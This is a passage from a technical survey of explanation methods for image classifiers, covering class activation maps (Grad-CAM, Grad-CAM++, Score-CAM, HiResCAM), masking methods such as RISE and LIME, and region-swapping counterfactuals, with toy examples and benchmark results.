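VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, has a final grid of 14 × 14 cells, so a Grad-CAM map contains 196 numbers for an image of about 50,000 pixels. The smooth contours in published pictures come from interpolating between cells. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps failed to highlight bicycles, probably because the frames are too thin for the grid.

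Zhou and colleagues saw the same limit when they used maps to draw boxes around objects. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7 × 7 grid, missed the object in 49.3% of cases, even with five guesses at the class. A version they cut back to get a 14 × 14 grid missed it in 43.0%, although it classified images less accurately.

Applying Grad-CAM to earlier layers gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects progressively worse at these layers, whose units respond to local detail such as edges. They instead multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. This restores sharp detail, but the detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps can change little when the network's weights are randomised.

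### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which makes small objects appear fainter. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each. A different object part activates each map, covering 15 cells in the first, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and the gradient is 1 wherever a map is active. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part appears about an eighth as bright as the largest, even though each active cell matters equally to the score.

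Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ come from second and third derivatives, which would normally be expensive. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid the expense by using $Y_c=\exp S_c$ as the score. If only linear and ReLU layers follow the feature maps, the higher derivatives are then powers of the first one, and wherever the gradient $g_{ij}=\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ isn't zero the coefficient simplifies to

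$$a^{kc}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g_{ij}\sum_{l,m}A^k_{lm}}$$

For positive gradients, the coefficient shrinks as the map's total activation grows, which gives small objects more weight relative to large ones. The computation still needs only one backward pass.

The drawback is that evidence against the class is lost. In the dog example, the second feature map has only negative gradients, so its weight is zero and the result is proportional to the first map alone. The two bottom cells rise from 0.25 to 0.5 of the maximum because the second map is no longer subtracted.

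Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, drop gradients, partly because of saturation and partly because a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large contribution. In one example, Grad-CAM gave three feature maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they kept only the part of the image that each map highlighted, the map with the largest weight raised the class score least.

Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the image. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, scales it to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it, which keeps the parts where the map is active and dims the rest. The network then scores the masked image. A softmax over the scores for all the feature maps turns them into weights that add up to 1, and the final map is the weighted sum of the feature maps.

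These weights are always positive, so Score-CAM cannot subtract anything either. In the dog example, it would brighten the top right cell at least slightly, even though that cell lowers the dog score.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the highlighted half of the pixels. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM did best partly because it chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the score, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. Score-CAM also did better when they removed the highest-rated pixels step by step, but by a smaller margin. The area under the probability curve, where lower is better, was 0.077 for Score-CAM and 0.089 for Grad-CAM.

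Score-CAM is far slower than Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward pass and one partial backward pass per image. Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every feature map, so a network that ends in 512 maps requires 512 passes. CLIP requires thousands, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on these methods. Some successors are faster. gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick the most promising feature maps and scores only those, which makes it about eight times faster on CLIP. ReciproCAM masks positions in the feature maps instead of the image, and is reportedly 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

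### Credit for places the network did not use

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM all multiply each feature map by a single number. This is harmless if the network treats every cell of the map alike, as it does with average pooling, but many networks treat cells differently.

Suppose the two feature maps from the dog example stay the same, but a layer with a separate weight for every cell replaces the average pooling. The weights are 1 for the top cells of the first map, −0.5 for the top cells of the second and 0 for all the bottom cells. The dog score is still 4 − 2 = 2, and the average gradients are still 0.5 and −0.25. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map, which gives the bottom cells a brightness of 0.25 even though they no longer affect the score.

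Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the fault to the averaging step and remove it. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives 4 for the top left cell, −2 for the top right and 0 for both bottom cells, which add up to the score of 2.

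Draelos and Carin's proof applies to networks with one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight, so the HiResCAM products are the terms that the network adds up to compute the score, apart from a constant. The proof doesn't cover networks with several final layers, or maps from an earlier layer. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in average pooling, such as standard ResNets and DenseNets. Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the average pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods. The fault in Grad-CAM thus affects networks like VGG much more than the ResNets that many people use it to explain.

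They also measured each map's distance from the locations that the network used. HiResCAM scored a perfect 0 for every class, but this adds nothing to the proof because HiResCAM itself defines those locations. People would probably choose Grad-CAM's map, even though it is less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 crowd workers, who judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet). In chest scans, Grad-CAM's map could mislead a doctor. For two lung abnormalities, it marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

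In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use part of the image, so a faithful saliency map should not highlight that part. They took a version of VGG-16 with a 14 × 14 final grid and permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows to zero. Each grid cell draws on a patch of the image much larger than itself, so the remaining rows still carried information from well below their own position. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the change.

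They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture showing two animals of the same class, one in the usable part and one in the disconnected strip. They made one set by joining pieces of real photographs and the other with an image generator. The table shows the size of each map inside the strip as a percentage of its total size, where size is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A faithful map would score 0.

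| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | gradients averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | score of the masked image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in score when the map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
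| Opti-CAM | weights optimised to raise the masked image's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern shared by the maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, which would score 49. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means about 5% of the map's squared values lay in the strip. The pictures were also a hard case, because the lower animal activates the same feature maps as the upper one. Even so, a reader of the Grad-CAM map would reasonably conclude that the network had used both animals. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients, but this didn't help much, since they still apply one weight to each whole feature map.

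HiResCAM made the opposite error. Its map was zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was disconnected from the score. The pixels in between could affect the score through cells higher up in the grid, but HiResCAM assigns that effect to the cells' own positions. Its guarantee therefore applies to positions in the last convolutional layer, and enlarging the map to fit the photograph can highlight the wrong pixels.

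### Negated gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose what they call counterfactual explanations. They change the sign of the gradient and leave the rest of Grad-CAM as it is:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In the dog example with average pooling, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and only the top right cell, which ordinary Grad-CAM discarded as negative, is still above zero after the ReLU. Setting the second feature map to zero there would raise the dog score from 2 to 3. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the method is meant to mark the regions whose removal would raise the network's confidence score for the chosen class.

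The output is still a coarse heatmap, closer to a saliency map of the evidence against the class than to a counterfactual. It marks where that evidence lies but doesn't specify what should replace it, so there is no altered image to inspect or run through the classifier. It also doesn't establish that removing the marked region would change the decision. That depends on the scores of the other classes, which the calculation doesn't include, and on how the network responds to losing a whole region, which a gradient can only estimate.

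### The family in 2026

Eshghi and colleagues find that no weighting rule is at once causally faithful, high-resolution, computationally light and usable on any model. They don't give an overall ranking, because papers use different layers, thresholds and tests. They still recommend Grad-CAM-style methods as a quick first check.

Much of the recent work changes something other than the weights. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own positive gradient and combines several layers to recover detail. Augmented Grad-CAM merges the maps from transformed copies of an image. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the logits of the target class and a similar class, such as husky and shih tzu, instead of the target logit alone. DiffCAM compares the image's features with those of reference images. Other variants replace feature maps with the patch tokens of vision transformers.

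Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, object that most methods use the same fixed settings for every image. Their method, ADAPT-CAM, calculates its settings afresh each time. For each feature map, it adds up the squared gradients to get $E_k$, and uses one extra backward pass to get $Q_k$, a measure of how quickly the gradients change around the current activations. Each map's contribution is then scaled by approximately

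$$\Big(1+\lambda\,\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\Big)^{-p}$$

A map whose gradients change quickly loses influence, because its gradient is a less reliable guide to what the feature contributes. The image determines both constants, λ and p. The constant λ is a weighted average of the ratios $E_k/Q_k$, so a map with a typical ratio keeps a fraction $2^{-p}$ of its contribution. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when a few maps account for most of the gradient.

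ADAPT-CAM also sharpens local contrast in the feature maps, fades out the weakest ones and blurs the result. Sahar and colleagues report that it matches or beats established methods on ImageNet and on a collection of flower photographs. Because it keeps a separate gradient for each cell, it avoids the averaging that made Grad-CAM's maps misleading. But after the contrast and blurring steps, the values no longer add up to the class score as they do in HiResCAM, and the blur can highlight neighbouring cells that the network did not use.

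## RISE and other methods that mask the image

Masking methods can work from a classifier's outputs alone, while gradient methods and class activation maps need access to the inside of the network. Masking methods hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and build a saliency map from the changes in the target class score. Most of them therefore work even on a classifier on a company's server that returns only scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods follow this pattern and differ in three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into one number per part.

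### Covering one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In the resulting occlusion map, the important places are those where the square lowers the probability most. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The score does not always depend on a strongly active feature. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

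Occlusion values are easy to interpret because each one is the fall in the score when a square of a given size and colour covers a given spot. The weakness is that the rest of the picture stays visible. In the toy bird classifier, covering one wing leaves the other visible, so the values are (0, 0, 1), the same as the gradient. A square large enough to cover both wings would lower the score by 3, so the map depends on the size of the square. Detecting redundant parts on opposite sides of a picture requires a method that hides several places at once.

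### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and greys out random selections of them. Each altered image z has a list z′ of ones and zeros for its visible and hidden superpixels, and a classifier score f(z). LIME fits a linear model to these pairs by minimising

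$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where D is the distance from the original image x, so images close to the original count most. The weights w are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues limited it to ten superpixels in their image examples, and explaining one decision of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

The superpixels limit what LIME can show. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial to the result and names Quick-Shift as the default algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No choice of superpixels would explain this model, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

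They also warn that a linear model may fit badly, as it does in the toy example. If we weight all eight combinations of patches equally, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.75 and weights of (1.5, 1.5, 1). It predicts 4.75 for the full picture, which actually scores 4, because a linear model can't represent a second wing that adds nothing when the first is already visible. If we count only the full picture and the three pictures with one patch missing, the weights are (0, 0, 1), as with occlusion. The choice of σ therefore affects which patch looks most important.

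Shapley values can also be computed for patches. The method adds patches to an empty picture in every possible order and credits each patch with the average rise in the score when it is added. In the toy example, a wing adds 3 if it comes before the other wing and 0 if it comes after, so each wing gets 1.5. The beak always adds 1, so it gets 1. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this is the only attribution method with four properties: the credits add up to the total change, interchangeable features get equal credit, irrelevant features get none, and the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their credits.

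Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of patches grows, because n patches have 2ⁿ combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. Kernel SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), estimates the values with a linear fit like LIME's but weights the altered images differently.

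### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispense with both superpixels and the linear model. RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 × 256, so that each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels and has soft edges.
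3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.
4. Multiply the image by this mask and record the probability of the target class.
5. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the masks, each weighted by its probability.

The importance of a pixel λ is the expected score given that the mask keeps the pixel:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb E\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb E[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

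Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is one of $N$ random masks, and $f$ is the probability of the target class. The approximation works because multiplying by $M_i(\lambda)$ drops the masks that hide pixel $\lambda$, and dividing by $\mathbb E[M]$, the probability that a mask keeps the pixel, corrects for the dropped masks.

The coarse grid addresses two problems with hiding pixels independently. Doing so can act like an adversarial example, and it would leave $2^{50176}$ possible masks to sample from, compared with $2^{49}$ for the grid before shifting.

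Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask requires one forward pass, so RISE is far slower than Grad-CAM, but it can explain any class of any image classifier. When ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

RISE scored 0.108 on ResNet-50 in the deletion test, where lower is better. LIME scored 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and a sliding square 0.142. The deletion test removes pixels, as did the test Wang and colleagues used for Score-CAM, so in both cases the test closely resembles the masking method it evaluates.

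RISE maps are also noisy. The formula divides by the expected number of times the masks keep a pixel, but the actual number varies, so some pixels are brighter by chance. The actual number is typically off by 10% with 100 masks and by 1.6% with 4,000. Finer grids make the problem worse. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave stable but coarse maps, while those with more than 12 stayed noisy unless there were more than 10,000 masks. Replacing the square cells with irregular polygons modestly improved results in deletion and insertion tests.

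### Why redundancy changes the ranking

In the toy classifier, suppose each mask keeps each patch half the time. If a mask keeps wing a, the wing term is 3 whether or not wing b is visible, and the beak adds 0.5 on average, so the expected score is 3.5. If a mask keeps the beak, at least one wing is visible three quarters of the time, so the expected score is 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25.

| Method | Wing a | Wing b | Beak |
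|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RISE, each patch kept 50% of the time | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| RISE, each patch kept 90% of the time | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.97 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A wing matters only when the other wing is hidden. Occlusion never hides both wings at once, so it gives each a score of zero. RISE hides the other wing in half the masks, and in half of the Shapley orders the other wing has not yet been added, so both methods give the wings a nonzero score. If RISE instead keeps 90% of the patches, the other wing is almost always visible and the beak scores highest. The ranking switches when the masks keep more than two thirds of the patches, so the fraction kept determines which part of the bird RISE identifies as most important.

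RISE's values are average scores rather than contributions, and they don't add up to the score of 4. A fourth patch that the classifier ignored would still get 2.75, the average over all masks, so only the differences above that level are informative.

### Searching for one mask

None of these values reveals that either wing is enough for "bird". Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a single mask that does answer such a question. Their mask m is 1 where the image stays and 0 where a fill replaces it, and Φ(x; m) is the resulting picture. They define two searches:

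$$\text{deletion:}\ \min_m\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x;m)),\qquad \text{preservation:}\ \min_m\ \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The deletion search looks for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score of class c, and the preservation search looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high. The constant λ sets the penalty for each pixel in the region. Both searches follow the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, so in practice, unlike RISE, they need access to the network's internals.

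The two searches can disagree even about a perfectly understood classifier:

| Size of region | Best region to keep | Best region to remove |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | a wing (score 3) | the beak (3 left) |
| Two patches | a wing and the beak (score 4) | both wings (1 left) |

Suppose a classifier labels an image "bird" whenever it shows at least one wing. A preservation mask marks the smallest region that is sufficient for that label, which is one wing, chosen arbitrarily since either would do. A deletion mask marks the smallest region whose removal changes the label, which is both wings, but it doesn't show that one would be enough. People often call the deletion region "necessary", but neither wing is necessary by itself.

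An unrestricted search can also find adversarial examples. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts, the mask put structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of removing the pole it was supposed to find. They prevented this by enlarging the mask from a 28 × 28 grid, penalising ragged shapes and randomly shifting the picture by a few pixels during the 300-step search. The final masks, found with blur as the fill, also lowered class scores quickly on 5,000 ImageNet pictures when constant colour or noise replaced the blur, which is good evidence that they had found real features.

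One mask for "chocolate sauce" marked a spoon rather than the jar full of sauce. This looked implausible, but it was correct about the classifier, since hiding the spoon by hand lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. The ImageNet pictures of that class also seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

The results still depend on λ, which has no natural value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the mask's area instead. For each of several areas from 5% to 80% of the image, they search for the smooth mask that keeps the score highest when everything outside it is blurred. The explanation is the smallest mask that reaches the original score.

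In Fong and colleagues' porcupine example, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask area grew, among masks smaller than the chosen one. Which mask counts as smallest depends on the search, which tries only a few areas and can miss the best mask for each. Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid that raises the score inside the mask and lowers it outside. In the toy example, with two patches to choose, the hybrid would pick both wings.

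### SEAMS

SEAMS is a preservation method from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. It can preserve a class probability or an internal representation, such as the classification token of a vision transformer. If g(x) is that output for the original image, SEAMS minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert g(\mathcal A(\tilde x))-g(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\alpha,\qquad M=\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,u/\bar u,\,0,\,1\big)$$

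The picture $\tilde x$ combines the pixels that the mask M keeps with a fill for the rest. $\mathcal A$ randomly crops, rotates and recolours this picture so that the mask can't depend on exact pixel values. Each pixel has a positive number u, with mean ū, and α is the budget for the whole mask. Raising u for one pixel lowers the share of all the others, which pushes the mask towards clear zeros and ones. The fill is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph mixed with a rotated, swirled and recoloured copy, so SEAMS needs no other images.

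Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods on two vision transformers. They removed the least important pixels first, kept only the top 10%, or removed the most important pixels first. In the first test the average colour filled the gaps, and in the other two they used interpolation from neighbouring pixels. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, where DAVE and LeGrad are gradient-based methods for transformers and iGOS++ is another method that optimises masks:

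| Method | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Most important removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 44.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

SEAMS does best on the two tests of whether the selected pixels are enough for the classification, but LeGrad and iGOS++ are clearly better at finding pixels whose removal sharply lowers the classifier's score. This is expected given SEAMS's objective. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, a SEAMS mask tends to include only one or a few of them, so the classifier can still use the others when those are removed.

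The 74.2% needs some caution because part of the score reflects how spread out the kept pixels are. Interpolation can rebuild much of a photograph from an even scatter of pixels. In a control on 100 images with the smaller ViT-S/16, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave an average class probability of 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for Integrated Gradients, while keeping randomly scattered pixels gave 51.6%. Masks made for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny scored slightly higher on ViT-S/16 (60.3%) than the transformer's own masks, so a high score doesn't show that a mask is specific to the network it explains. However, masks for the two networks overlapped far less (0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than masks from repeated runs on the transformer (0.62).

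The benchmark version of SEAMS took 6,000 forward and backward passes per image, which ran in 49 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Cutting this to 600 passes and 5 seconds lowered the score on the first test slightly and raised it on the second, because shorter searches produce masks that are less sparse.

### The fill is part of the explanation

Every masking method has to fill the masked region with something, because a network can't process an image with missing pixels. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of cuckoo, the pixels that SEAMS kept gave a class probability of 1.00 when the rest was blurred and 0.26 when the rest was grey. Over ten images, the averages were 0.93 and 0.68. The kept pixels were often enough only in combination with the blurred outline of the scene, so a claim that certain pixels suffice is incomplete without a description of the fill.

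Every simple way of replacing hidden pixels misses some features. RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero, so it can't hide objects whose colour has the value zero. Input×Gradient has the same limitation. Blur barely changes a clear sky, so it can't reveal that a classifier relies on one. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that uses random pixels instead of a grey square, but these look no more natural than the square.

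Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden region, given what is still visible. They show that only this approach is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It requires a good model of which images are likely. It also changes what masking tests, because the fill can restore the evidence that the mask removed. For example, if a bird's wing is hidden but the rest of the bird is visible, the region will mostly be filled with wings.

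Partly masking an image can also produce responses that the full image does not. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) gradually revealed pairs of images that differed only in their backgrounds and measured the difference between their scores along the way. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The part that agreed with the difference between the fully revealed images barely changed, while the response from pairs with almost equal final scores more than quadrupled.

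*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) avoids much of this mismatch by training the classifier on both masked and complete images. A second network draws the mask, and noise with the same average and spread as the image fills the hidden area. But the method can't explain an existing classifier. The network that draws the mask also receives the whole image, so it could pass on the answer through the mask's shape, just as the positions of highlighted words may have revealed it in Jacovi and Goldberg's text systems.

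## Counterfactuals that swap or remove image regions

Region-based counterfactuals show how many parts of an image would have to change before the classifier gave a different answer, whereas a saliency map only ranks those parts. They remove a set of regions or replace it with material from another photograph. In the toy bird classifier, the smallest set whose removal changes the answer is the two wing patches, which the plain gradient and single-patch occlusion both scored at zero.

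### Removing segments until the class changes

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, search for such sets in real photographs. Their method, SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual), needs only the classifier's scores:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels, as LIME does.
2. Replace each segment in turn with a fill, such as the image's average colour, and run the classifier.
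3. If no single replacement changes the class, take the segment that lowered the original class's score most and try adding each of the others to it.
4. Keep extending whichever untried set has lowered the score most, until a set changes the class.

In one example, a photograph of a chihuahua was divided into 37 segments, and replacing two segments near the nose changed the classifier's answer to "French bulldog". The two breeds have similar eyes, so the eyes do less to distinguish them than people might expect. Counterfactuals made with other segmentations and fills also involved the nose.

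The search can return more patches than necessary. In the toy example, it starts with the beak, the only patch whose removal on its own lowers the score. Adding one wing doesn't lower the score further, so it adds the other and returns all three patches. An optional final step tests every subset of the result and reduces it to the two wings. On 100 cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens found a smaller subset in two cases and none in 96. The check ran out of time on the other two, one of which had 23 segments and therefore more than eight million subsets. A set that passes may still not be the smallest in the image, because the check tests only subsets of the search's result.

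SEDC took an average of 2.79 seconds to explain each cat photograph on a laptop, compared with 26.13 seconds for LIME and 34.75 for SHAP. When Vermeire and Martens removed the same number of segments as SEDC had, but chose those ranked highest by LIME or SHAP, the class changed in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. The figure for SEDC was 100%, but only because it removes segments until the class changes.

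A variant, SEDC-T, searches for an edit that changes the prediction to a chosen class, which makes it useful for explaining misclassifications. Vermeire and Martens applied it to 2,121 misclassified images with the correct class as the target, and it succeeded within 15 seconds on 86% of them. In an image of a beacon misclassified as a missile, it removed clouds that looked like an exhaust plume. It often failed on computer mice in pictures of whole desks. In one such picture, the network predicted "fly" even when only the mouse was left. Heavily edited images like this one are unlike the training data, so the new prediction may be weak evidence of how the network classified the original photograph.

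### Copying regions from another image

Removing a segment shows what supported the old class, but not what the new class would need in its place. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu et al., 2019) takes the replacement from a second photograph. The network classifies the query image I as class c and the distractor image I′ as class c′. The method aims to copy as few regions as possible from I′ into I so that the network classifies I as c′.

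The copying happens inside the network. Goyal and colleagues split it into a first part f, which turns an image into a grid of feature cells, and a second part g, which turns the grid into class scores. The edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

Here a has a 1 for each query cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any cell can go into any position. The goal is to use as few ones in a as possible while making g give c′ the highest score.

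Testing every combination of swaps would take far too long, so Goyal and colleagues choose one swap at a time. On the 7 × 7 grid of their VGG-16 bird classifier, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first swaps. Their exhaustive search runs g on each, keeps the one that most raises the log-probability of c′, and repeats until the decision changes. Like SEDC, it can miss two regions that matter only together.

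The relaxed search replaces the ones and zeros in a and P with fractions that add up to 1, and optimizes them by gradient descent. A penalty pushes the fractions towards 0 or 1. On bird images, the relaxed search found the same swap as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases.

Changing the decision took an average of 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits and 1.46 for Sanskrit characters. For birds, it took 7.4 swaps (1.85 seconds per image) when c′ was a random species and 5.3 swaps (1.34 seconds) when it was a similar one. The swaps can also explain errors. The network mistook a red-winged blackbird, whose red spot was barely visible, for a bronzed cowbird, and the best swap copied a red spot from another blackbird.

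Goyal and colleagues change the classifier's decision by swapping cells between the feature grids of two photographs, rather than by editing a photograph itself. They paste the matching pixels together only as an illustration. The network's final layers produce the new decision from the edited grid, which is good evidence about those layers. But each cell also carries information about its surroundings, and there may be no real photograph that would produce the mixed grid.

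### Parts that do not fit

In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the distractor bird's long legs replace the query bird's head. In another, the neck is a sensible region to swap, but the two birds have different poses. Overall, the swapped regions showed the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time.

Mismatches are unsurprising because the search selects swaps only by how much they change the score. Suppose the last layers average the cells, so that position doesn't matter. The swap that most narrows the gap between the two logits then replaces the query cell that most favours the old class with the distractor cell that most favours the new one, whether or not the two cells show the same part.

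Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a second network that rates how likely two cells are to show the same part. They also let the search draw on several distractor photographs. These are their results for birds with VGG-16:

| Version | Swaps needed | Same part in both birds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' search | 5.5 | 8.3% | 0.81 |
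| With part matching | 6.8 | 22.0% | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 3.5 | 13.8% | 9.98 |
| With both, testing only the best-matched 10% of pairs | 3.9 | 35.3% | 1.15 |

Part matching alone raised the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8, so the smallest edit that changes the network's prediction often doesn't make sense to people. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain misclassified digits and doodles by changing them. The participants made larger edits than necessary, moving the picture towards a typical example of the other class.

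The edits also depend on the distractor image. Goyal and colleagues found that the best place to edit the query agreed 78% of the time across distractor photographs of the same species, but only 42% across different species. The lower figure is reasonable, since "why not a cormorant?" and "why not a gull?" are different questions. The higher figure suggests that the choice of photograph has little effect on where the first edit goes. It has more effect on how many edits follow, as the fall from 5.5 swaps to 3.5 shows, so the number of swaps depends on the distractor as well as on the query image and the network.

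*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) allows swaps only inside the outline of the animal. On birds with ResNet-50, this lowered the average number of swaps from 3.2, with Vandenhende and colleagues' method, to 3.0. The restriction also rules out some correct explanations, such as swapping the copyright tag that the horse classifier relied on.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* changes pixels gradually instead of pasting in a whole region. For a scan classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased, and a small set of that scan's pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" classification. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan step by step towards the values in that set, and enlarges the rectangle if the class doesn't change. The classifier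 runs on the edited image itself, so the change of class is real. With a limit on how different the images could look, the method succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images. But it transfers only pixel values, not their arrangement, so the edit may not look like a tumour. The researchers accept this because they want to expose cases where a meaningless change is enough to produce a "diseased" classification.

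### SCOUT: maps instead of a search

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, replace the search with a product of three saliency maps. For cell (i, j), the value is

$$d_{ij} = a_{ij}(h_c)\,\Big(\max_{k,l} a_{kl}(h_{c'}) - a_{ij}(h_{c'})\Big)\,a_{ij}(s)$$

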